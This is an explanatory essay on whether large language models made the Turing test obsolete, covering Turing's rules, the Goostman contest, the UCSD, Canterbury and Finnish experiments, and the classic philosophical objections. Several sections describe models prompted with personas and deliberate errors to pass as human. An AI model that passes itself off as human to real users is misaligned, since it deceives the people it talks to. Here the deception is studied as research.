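# Did large language models make the Turing test obsolete?

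## What is the Turing test, and who says language models killed it?

The Turing test is a game in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to address the question of whether machines can think. For decades, the programs entered in such games were easy to identify as machines. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, are much harder to identify, and they are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2022, journalists and researchers have announced that these models passed the test, broke it, killed it, or showed that it had always been worthless. These are different claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the test's rules, which are less settled than its fame suggests.

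### The game Turing described

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a party game. Answering the original question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

Three people play the first version of the game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C) of either sex, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the woman. They answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that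 she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether it would fool the interrogator as often as a man does. This question replaces "Can machines think?"

On a literal reading of the passage, the machine pretends to be a woman, and a few commentators take it that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, finds that unlikely. Later in the paper Turing gives the part of B to a man, and in a broadcast two years afterwards he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. What people now call the Turing test follows Copeland's reading. An interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side, who both claim to be the human, and picks the one they think is telling the truth. This is a three-party test, and the two hidden players are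 called witnesses, Turing's own word.

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but Copeland lists long pauses and plausible arithmetic mistakes among the tricks the machine may use.

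Turing described the game differently in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The discussion survives in print as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* In this two-party version, each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness, who may be a person or a machine. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he worried that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time, "without proper consideration".

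In a two-party test, a juror who calls every witness a machine will catch every machine without being able to tell machines from people. A score from such a test therefore means little unless we also know how often the same jurors judge real people to be human. In a three-party test, the interrogator gains nothing by suspecting everyone, because they must choose exactly one of the two witnesses as the human.

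### Three ways to pass

Turing never wrote down a full set of rules. He fixed neither how long a game should last nor how many games a machine has to play, and the encyclopedia's entry records a lasting disagreement about the score. Three rules are in use:

- The 30% rule: interrogators are wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.
- The chance rule: interrogators do no better than they would by tossing a coin.
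- The man–woman rule: interrogators are wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

We can compare these rules by win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A machine needs a win rate of 30% under the 30% rule and 50% under the chance rule, though some accounts require more than 50%. Under the man–woman rule, it has to match men's success rate in the original game. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, the machine needs 40%.

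The 30% rule is the best known and has the weakest claim to be Turing's. It comes from his prediction that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast for roughly the year 2000, and Turing didn't say in it that a machine which fulfilled it would have passed. The misreading is even harder to defend given his 1952 broadcast. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing said there it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The simpler explanation for the two dates is that he had two levels of play in mind, and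 expected promising play by 2000 but real success no earlier than 2052, though he may instead have grown more cautious in the two years between the predictions.

Turing didn't propose the chance rule either. Its appeal is statistical, because at a win rate of 50% the interrogators have shown no ability to tell the machine from the person. The man–woman rule is the closest to what he wrote. Copeland treats the opening game as part of the scoring, though a biographer called it a red herring. The man–woman rule is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to run both games under the same conditions to compare the results.

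A contest in June 2014, eight years before the first headlines about LLMs, showed how much the choice matters. The University of Reading held it at the Royal Society in London on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, with five chatbots and thirty judges. Each judge had five five-minute sessions, typing with a human and a machine at the same time and then saying which was which. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, won, fooling ten of the thirty judges, or 33%. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the character's age made it perfectly reasonable for him not to know everything. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) gave the pass mark as more than 30% and declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

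They were right by the 30% rule, but only just. If one of the ten judges Goostman fooled had chosen differently, the score would have been nine out of thirty, and the organisers' mark was more than 30%. Goostman failed by the chance rule, since two in three judges identified it correctly. Thirty games is a small sample, though, and judges who tossed coins would make ten or fewer mistakes about one time in twenty. The man–woman rule can't be applied to Goostman, because the event included no games between a man and a woman.

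Experts disputed the result within days. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports the objections of Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing there, and Proudfoot also denies that the program passed. Proudfoot notes that posing as a foreign teenager did not in itself break the rules, since Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". One of the judges, the science writer Bennie Mols, took 30% to be Turing's criterion and agreed in Communications of the ACM that Goostman had met it, but was unimpressed and concluded that the test was outdated and "more for fun than for science". The 2014 coverage of Goostman, a chatbot far simpler than any LLM, already showed the pattern of the later coverage.

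### The headlines, 2022 to 2026

The first language model to set off such a story was Google's LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). On 11 June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed LaMDA was sentient. Google told him he was mistaken and put him on paid leave, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). Commentators immediately brought up the Turing test. TechRadar's *Google AI shares our wants and needs* (2022) denied that LaMDA was sentient but described it as "clearly passing the Turing test". By 5 July, the columnist Jason Walsh had published *It's time to retire the Turing Test* (2022).

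Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA were not a Turing test. His job, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), was to find out whether the system showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. There was no human witness to compare it with, and Lemoine knew throughout that he was typing to a program, so he had no identity to guess. In a remark that Prater (2022) quotes in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, he compares LaMDA to a young child, but he begins with "If I didn't know exactly what it was". The interrogator in Turing's game doesn't know which witness is the machine. The episode did show that a person can know he is dealing with a machine and still credit it with a mind.

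OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023, Nature ran the headline *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (Nature, 2023), followed by "the race is on for new ways to assess AI". But there was no agreement that a model had passed the test. Later that year, the title *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* (The Conversation) implied that none had.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post that the test had gone "whooshing by". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the company, answered in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself* (Marcus) with an experiment from the University of California San Diego (UCSD). In it, humans still outscored the machines, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did worse than ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. ELIZA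 played a psychotherapist by matching key words in the user's typing to canned replies, and experimenters now use it as a weak comparison. Altman seems to have meant something looser than a scored game. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he spoke of a "spiritual Turing test", of which GPT-3, a model from 2020, had given the first glimmer.

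Headlines became more confident as UCSD's results came in. One from June 2024 was *ChatGPT Might Have Passed The Turing Test, New Study Suggests* (Spalding, 2024). The complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell complained to Communications of the ACM that year that people say "glibly" that language models have passed, "which in fact they haven't". After the UCSD group reported in 2025 that interrogators had picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person more than half the time, a headline read *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* (Popular Science).

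On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society, where Goostman had won in 2014, and the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper with a meeting co-sponsored by the ACM (*Turing Test 75th Anniversary Celebration*, 2025). The computer scientist Wendy Hall hosted, and the main speakers were Marcus, the computing pioneer Alan Kay and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. More than 175 people came and over 1,000 followed online, and the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025) lists the BBC, the Financial Times, The Economist and Bloomberg among the interested media.

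Accounts of what the meeting concluded differ. The reporter for Communications of the ACM described an agreement that the test "has had its day" in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM). The science writer Philip Ball heard a near-unanimous judgment that the test is "pretty meaningless, and always was", and titled his article *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* (Ball). An attendee who wrote up the sessions the next day reported in *75 Years of the Turing Test* (malm) that the panel on the test's relevance broadly agreed that machines had probably passed it already, at least in superficial terms. Each account could fairly describe part of the day, but establishing that machines have passed the test takes experiments, not talks and panels. The same attendee noted that few speakers came from industry and that most of the others were sceptical.

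Nature also returned to the subject that October. According to the blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025), the Nature article reported that language models have killed the test and asked whether anyone needs a replacement. The post objects that many of the people quoted in the article took the chance to dismiss Turing's whole idea. *The Next Turing Tests* (King's E-Lab, 2025), the announcement for a second anniversary meeting at King's College, Cambridge, in the middle of the month, stated as fact that "we have machines that can pass the Turing Test".

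The latest round of claims began when the journal PNAS published the UCSD experiment with GPT-4.5 in 2026. The university's own release, *AI can seem more human than real humans* (UC San Diego), described only how human AI can seem. The Week went further on 9 June with *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), and repeated a line from The Independent that the test determines whether a machine can show the same intelligence as a human being. Both the model and the result were by then more than a year old, so one experiment had produced two waves of "passed" headlines. On 14 September Richard Glover followed with *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (The Skeptic), whose headline also calls for a new benchmark. Glover correctly notes that some variants weaken the test by applying it to a single subject, although Turing himself proposed one of these variants in 1952.

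### Four claims under one headline

Across these years the phrase "the Turing test is dead" has covered four separate claims.

One claim is that machines have passed the Turing test. Rao's headline makes it, as did Popular Science in 2025 and the organisers of the Goostman contest in 2014. This is a claim about experiments, and whether it is true depends on which of the three rules one applies, how long the interrogators ask questions, and who they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that no reported test has yet met Turing's specifications and that every announcement of the test's obsolescence has so far been premature, though its list of candidates ends with ChatGPT-4.

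Another claim is that a machine ruined the test by passing it. Nature's 2023 headline used the word "broke", and the blog's account of the 2025 article used "killed", which means the same thing here. On this view, the test was worth something until a machine passed it without having whatever the test was meant to detect. This claim can be true only if the first one is, and the first was still in serious doubt when Nature's headline appeared.

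Ball's title raises the claim that the Turing test was never a good test. This is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs ruined it, since ChatGPT could not have ruined a test that was always meaningless. The claim could also be true even if no machine has passed the test. Marcus took this position in his reply to Altman, saying that humans were still ahead and adding, "But honestly, who cares?"

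The remaining claim is that something should replace the test. It appears in the second half of Nature's 2023 headline and in The Skeptic's. Walsh's "retire" and Communications of the ACM's "sunset" are weaker, because someone can give up a test without wanting to replace it.

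## Have language models passed the test?

Some models have passed by the chance rule, at least in conversations of five to fifteen minutes with people who have no special training in spotting machines. A team in New Zealand that applied the man–woman rule reported a clear failure, though it tested an older model. Most of the evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists who began running Turing tests at UCSD in 2023.

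### Two-party tests, 2023 and 2024

The largest test of LLMs was a game that the company AI21 Labs put online in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in the first month. They recognised people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, so the bots passed as human in about 40% of their games.

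The numbers are enormous, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. Jones and Bergen (2023) pointed out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that a 20-second limit on each turn left no room for complex questions. Both players were also guessing at once, so people spent part of their two minutes trying to prove they were human. Without a weak program for comparison, nobody could tell whether a bot fooled a player because it was convincing or because the player wasn't paying attention.

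Jones and Bergen ran a website where each player was either an interrogator or a witness, games lasted up to five minutes, and interrogators could face ELIZA as well as GPT-4. They analysed 4,730 games. GPT-4's results depended heavily on its prompt. Interrogators judged it human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. They judged real people human in 66% of games and ELIZA in 22%. The best prompt described a young, sassy person who types fast in lower case, knows little and is bad at maths.

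Jones and Bergen (2024) adapted that prompt for a controlled experiment with 500 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, they reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. The title is based on GPT-4's score, which was not statistically different from 50%. But a separate group of interrogators, randomly assigned to question real people, judged them human in 67% of games, significantly more often. If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4 from a person, the two figures would have been about equal, so the title claims more than the experiment showed.

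The gap closed in a repeat with undergraduates, which *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added in its published version. The newer GPT-4o scored 77% and real people 71%. In a side study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people and language models read transcripts instead of asking questions, which is closer to how most of us come across chatbots online. Neither experiment put a person and a machine side by side.

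### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that they have. Jones and Bergen posted a preprint in March 2025, and PNAS published the paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 UCSD psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator typed to two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen for up to five minutes and then judged which one was human. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages.

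The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
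|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

A finding that interrogators did "no better than chance" is a null result, meaning the experimenters looked for an ability and didn't find it. Bored interrogators clicking at random would produce the same finding, and so might an experiment with too few games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA for this reason. Bored interrogators would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but these did so in 23% of games, so they were paying attention.

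The ELIZA check shows only that the experiment could detect a large difference. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students. That is not significantly below 50%, but it is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't have this problem, because its score was clearly different from chance. If interrogators had guessed at random, they would have picked it as the human in about 127 of 254 games, with a standard deviation of 8. They picked it in 185, more than seven standard deviations higher. Random guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a trillion experiments. A few gullible interrogators didn't produce the result either, since each met this witness only once.

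An interrogator who had reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so in a sense people could tell it from a human but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen consider whether this counts as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, and that some would regularly beat others at this game. Turing asked how often the interrogator decides wrongly, and by that measure GPT-4.5 passed comfortably.

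Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on the rule. It won 50 of 141 games, so it passed the 30% rule, which requires 43. It failed the chance rule, because it would have won about 70 games if interrogators had guessed at random, and a shortfall of 20 is more than three standard deviations. The results also differed between the two groups of interrogators. GPT-4.5 won less than 30% of its games with students. It won 42% of its games with Prolific participants, which was not significantly below chance, but there were only 76 of those games.

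To test conversations longer than five minutes, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which 205 people from Prolific had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5, given the persona prompt, replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed again by the chance rule, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was marginally significant.

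The extra time may still have helped the interrogators. GPT-5's lower score doesn't show whether it did, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% with five minutes to 56% with fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if more time makes machines easier to catch.

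### The failure at Canterbury

An experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025, revised August 2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues tried to follow Turing's paper as literally as possible. They brought people into separate rooms on campus, set no time limit, and had each interrogator label each of two laptops "human" or "computer". Interrogators correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

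They also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, as the man–woman rule requires. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16, so the men won 21 (57%). GPT-4-Turbo had to match that rate, but it won one game (3%) and failed by all three rules.

Temtsin and colleagues couldn't distinguish the men's score statistically from 50%, so in this experiment the man–woman rule and the chance rule set nearly the same passing score. If men did about as well against UCSD's interrogators, GPT-4.5 would pass the man–woman rule with its 73%, while GPT-5 and LLaMa would be almost exactly at the passing score. That is a guess, because nobody ran the man–woman game at UCSD, and with 37 games the men's true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

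Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits in the earlier studies explain why one team found a machine that beats people at the test while another found one that almost nobody mistakes for a person. Their own data give this little support. Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide in the games with the computer, but the few who decided within five minutes were all correct, and the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right.

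The model and its prompt are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2023. They told it to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences while frequently making grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. They also told it to pause before answering, as a person would, but a language model can't do that alone because the software around it determines when a reply appears. At UCSD, the software added the delay. The two sets of results are compatible, since GPT-4o, also an older model, did badly at UCSD without a persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other LLMs, but the UCSD results with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are strong evidence against that.

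Diane Proudfoot, one of the Canterbury researchers, objects more broadly that no earlier test met Turing's terms. She and her colleagues argue that all of them limited the time and compared the machine's success rate with 50% or 30% instead of with a man's success at playing a woman. Experimenters who work online also can't see what is going on around their participants. The point about the benchmark is correct, and it means that the UCSD models have not passed by the rule closest to Turing's text. The point about time is weaker, because Turing neither set a limit nor forbade one, and the only duration in his paper is five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues also had to fill gaps in Turing's description, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain their approach complies with his ideas.

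### The persona dispute and a test in Finland

Much of the argument over the UCSD results concerns the persona prompt. GPT-4.5 won 73% of games with it and about 36% without it, so perhaps the researchers who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Temtsin and colleagues compare the persona in the 2024 prompt, a sassy young person who is bad at maths, to Eugene Goostman's 13-year-old boy, because both characters give the interrogator a reason to excuse poor answers.

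Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions. ELIZA consists entirely of them, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt a persona without a prompt. These are good replies to the charge of cheating, but Jones and Bergen concede that the models, though able to act the part, couldn't work out for themselves what it was. Bergen drew the same distinction when he spoke to UC San Diego.

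In a Finnish experiment from May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt. They described the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. This character is close to the one in the UCSD prompt. ChatGPT 5.2 may have picked it up from the UCSD papers, which had been public for years, but no researcher had to supply it.

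The experiment also addressed two other objections. It had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges were Finns writing in Finnish, whereas the UCSD tests were in English with participants in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to struggle, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance.

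The judges did not reliably tell the machine from the human. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but it came mostly from the machine.

However, 36 games are too few to estimate the judges' accuracy precisely. Of the 33 judges who decided, 17 were right, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. If Finns could pick out the human 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. Segersven and Henttonen counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, so the small sample made passing easier. They also didn't include a weak program such as ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize one.

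The design also helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer and instructing it to match, so judges couldn't use length as a clue. Although the games had no time limit and ran long, the judges asked only about five questions each on average, partly because everyone was answering someone else's questions at the same time.

The Finnish result does rule out anything like Canterbury's 36 out of 37. ChatGPT 5.2 was not easy to catch even without a time limit or the researcher's persona, and in a language other than English. A smaller experiment provides weak support for this. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats among 17 people and 19 language models, all acting as both judges and respondents, in which people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

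### Expert interrogators and the 2029 bet

All these interrogators were amateurs. Students took part for course credit, Prolific users for a fee, and the Finns for a chance at one of four €50 gift cards. Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to test experts in AI or psychology, reward accuracy, and let interrogators practice with feedback.

The limited evidence on whether skill helps interrogators is mixed. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did better the more games they had played and the more they knew about LLMs. Knowledge made no difference in 2024, and neither knowledge nor frequent chatbot use helped in the three-party studies. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that never awarded its top prize, had expert judges on its panels, but it ended before ChatGPT was released. The closest thing to a modern test with specialists is one that Segersven and a colleague,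 Ilkka Arminen, ran among rock climbers. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Turing might not have minded the lack of experts, since he said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. The Canterbury team kept computer scientists and philosophers out of its games with the computer for that reason. An expert who could reliably identify GPT-5 as a machine would not show that it had failed Turing's test. But experts would be the best interrogators for finding out whether anyone can still tell the model from a person.

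The rules of a well-known bet address that question more directly. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. A committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete against one computer. Each judge interviews all four contestants for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of conversation per trial, and a session needs at least three trials.

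To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A real person in the computer's place could fail the ranking requirement if the judges found two of the others more human. The rules allow every candidate to invent a life story, so the computer could adopt a persona.

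No UCSD or Finnish study came close to meeting these conditions. In the longest UCSD games, an interrogator had 15 minutes to divide between two witnesses, while the bet's rules allow two hours for each candidate. Kurzweil himself expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed, and he dismissed the claim that Goostman had.

The bet is still open. Forecasters on Metaculus give an 85% chance that a computer will pass under the bet's rules in time, in response to Matthew_Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. On a separate question about a long test with informed, adversarial interrogators, their median date for the first pass is May 2029, less than eight months before the bet's deadline.

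## Was it ever a test of intelligence?

Most researchers who accept that language models can pass the Turing test don't infer that the models are intelligent. *RogueAI* (2026), which introduces a detective game about lying chatbots, says that models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers see this as evidence of intelligence "in any robust sense". Some of the sceptics think Turing never meant his test to measure intelligence, while others think he did and was wrong.

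### What Turing meant

Turing called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", and Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot take this literally. On their reading, a machine that does well in the game thinks, but a machine that does badly may think too. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think so differently from us that it plays badly, and he replied that this needn't worry anyone if some other machine plays well. The game therefore doesn't define thinking, and Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that he didn't want to give a definition.

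In her 2024 Science essay, *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell reads Turing's imitation game as a philosophical thought experiment, directed at people who felt sure that a mere machine couldn't think even in principle. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon cites Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, who remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda. Gandy recalled that Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, and sometimes giggled as he read passages aloud.

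Gandy's recollection helps explain why the paper has so few rules, but it doesn't settle what Turing thought a pass would prove. According to Gandy, Turing wanted to persuade people that computers were capable of behaviour we would have to call intelligent. A story about a machine that talks as well as a person would persuade only those who agreed that such a machine would be thinking. So Turing could have meant the game as a thought experiment and also believed that any machine that passed would be thinking. He probably didn't intend it as a protocol for psychology experiments.

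Turing did imagine a demanding conversation. As Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?*, he compared the game to an oral examination, which reveals whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the witness's sonnet, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan.

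Someone who thinks the Turing test never measured intelligence can still say that language models made it obsolete, if they mean that passing it is no longer good evidence of intelligence. Until recently only people could hold an open-ended conversation, so conversation was good evidence of intelligence even if the two are different things. A machine that converses well without thinking would undermine that evidence, as a skilled forger makes a signature less reliable. But anyone who argues this needs evidence, beyond the test result, that the machine doesn't think.

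### Objections older than ChatGPT

The main arguments against the test date from between 1980 and 1995, when no program came close to passing.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected that the test's result depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is, which the rules barely specify. People also readily credit machines with minds, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's program. His secretary had watched him build ELIZA, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Rapaport describes a user who played Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. When the program happened to repeat an earlier remark at a point where it cast new light on the play, the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" Rapaport comments that this revealed more about the user than about ELIZA.

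Proudfoot replies that the game guards against this tendency. An interrogator who knows that one witness is a machine has a reason to be suspicious, and even a gullible interrogator has to choose between the two. The UCSD results support her, since ELIZA won less than a quarter of its games there. The ELIZA effect can't by itself explain why people picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person. Hayes and Ford's point about the judges still holds, though, because a machine that passes has only convinced the particular people who judged it.

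In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the test. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its answers, and passing a test based only on the answers doesn't guarantee that the machine is intelligent.

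The usual reply is that nobody could build this machine. Take a conversation of only 1,000 characters, fewer than 200 words, in an alphabet of 30 characters. With 30 possibilities at each position, the number of different strings is

30^1000 ≈ 10^1477,

because the logarithm of 30 to base 10 is about 1.477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only two characters made sense at each position, 2^1000 strings would remain, or about 10^301.

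So no actual machine has passed by looking up whole conversations in such a table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these could hold only a minuscule fraction of the table, so the model must work out its replies in some more compact way. Block's point about the meaning of intelligence still stands, because it requires only that the machine be possible in principle. A pass doesn't show what the compact method is or whether it amounts to thinking. The argument from the table's size is also strongest for long, unpredictable conversations. If the interrogator only asks how your day has been, a modest stock of canned answers can handle much of the conversation.

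In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that a computer could pass Turing's test without understanding a word. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules to match the shapes to other shapes, and sends back answers so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does.

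Many of Searle's critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics can insist that the man's head would then contain some understanding he has no access to, but by this point the two sides mostly just have different intuitions.

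Turing answered a related objection in 1950. Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet out of felt emotion before anyone could call it the equal of a brain. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that someone thinks is to be that person, whereas in practice we politely assume that everyone does. Anyone who rejects conversation as evidence of a machine's mind therefore has to explain why it is good enough for people. For LLMs, there is a fairly good explanation. Other people have brains and childhoods like ours, while a language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect it to sound like someone who understands whether or not it does.

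Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thought the test was too narrow. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) describes islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They count a thing as flying only if observers can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and bats fail. French believed that Turing's interrogator could catch any machine similarly, by asking, for example, how well "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. People tend to give similar answers to such questions because they have lived in human bodies and cultures. A machine without that history would fail, however intelligent it was.

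This does little to weaken Turing's claim if passing the test was only meant to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. French's forecast looks poor, at least for short games with amateur judges. Models with no human experience of the world have passed these games, presumably because the text they learned from is full of human associations.

The game also rewards a machine for hiding what it does better than people. Turing accepted this, as the slow, wrong answer to a sum in his sample dialogue shows. A defender of the test can say that hiding an ability well also takes intelligence, because the machine has to anticipate what the interrogator expects of a person. But the UCSD researchers did much of that anticipating when they wrote the persona prompt.

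### What the interrogators in San Diego tested

In practice the test measures whatever interrogators choose to ask about. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's three-party games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign that the witness was human.

This was a sensible strategy. A machine that could discuss the scansion of a sonnet would have been astonishing in 1950, but a chatbot can now do it more readily than most people, so a good answer to a hard question may count against a witness. Interrogators have to look for something that people still do better. In this sense, the models have changed what the test measures, although its rules are the same. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that these traits "aren't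 the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing had in mind.

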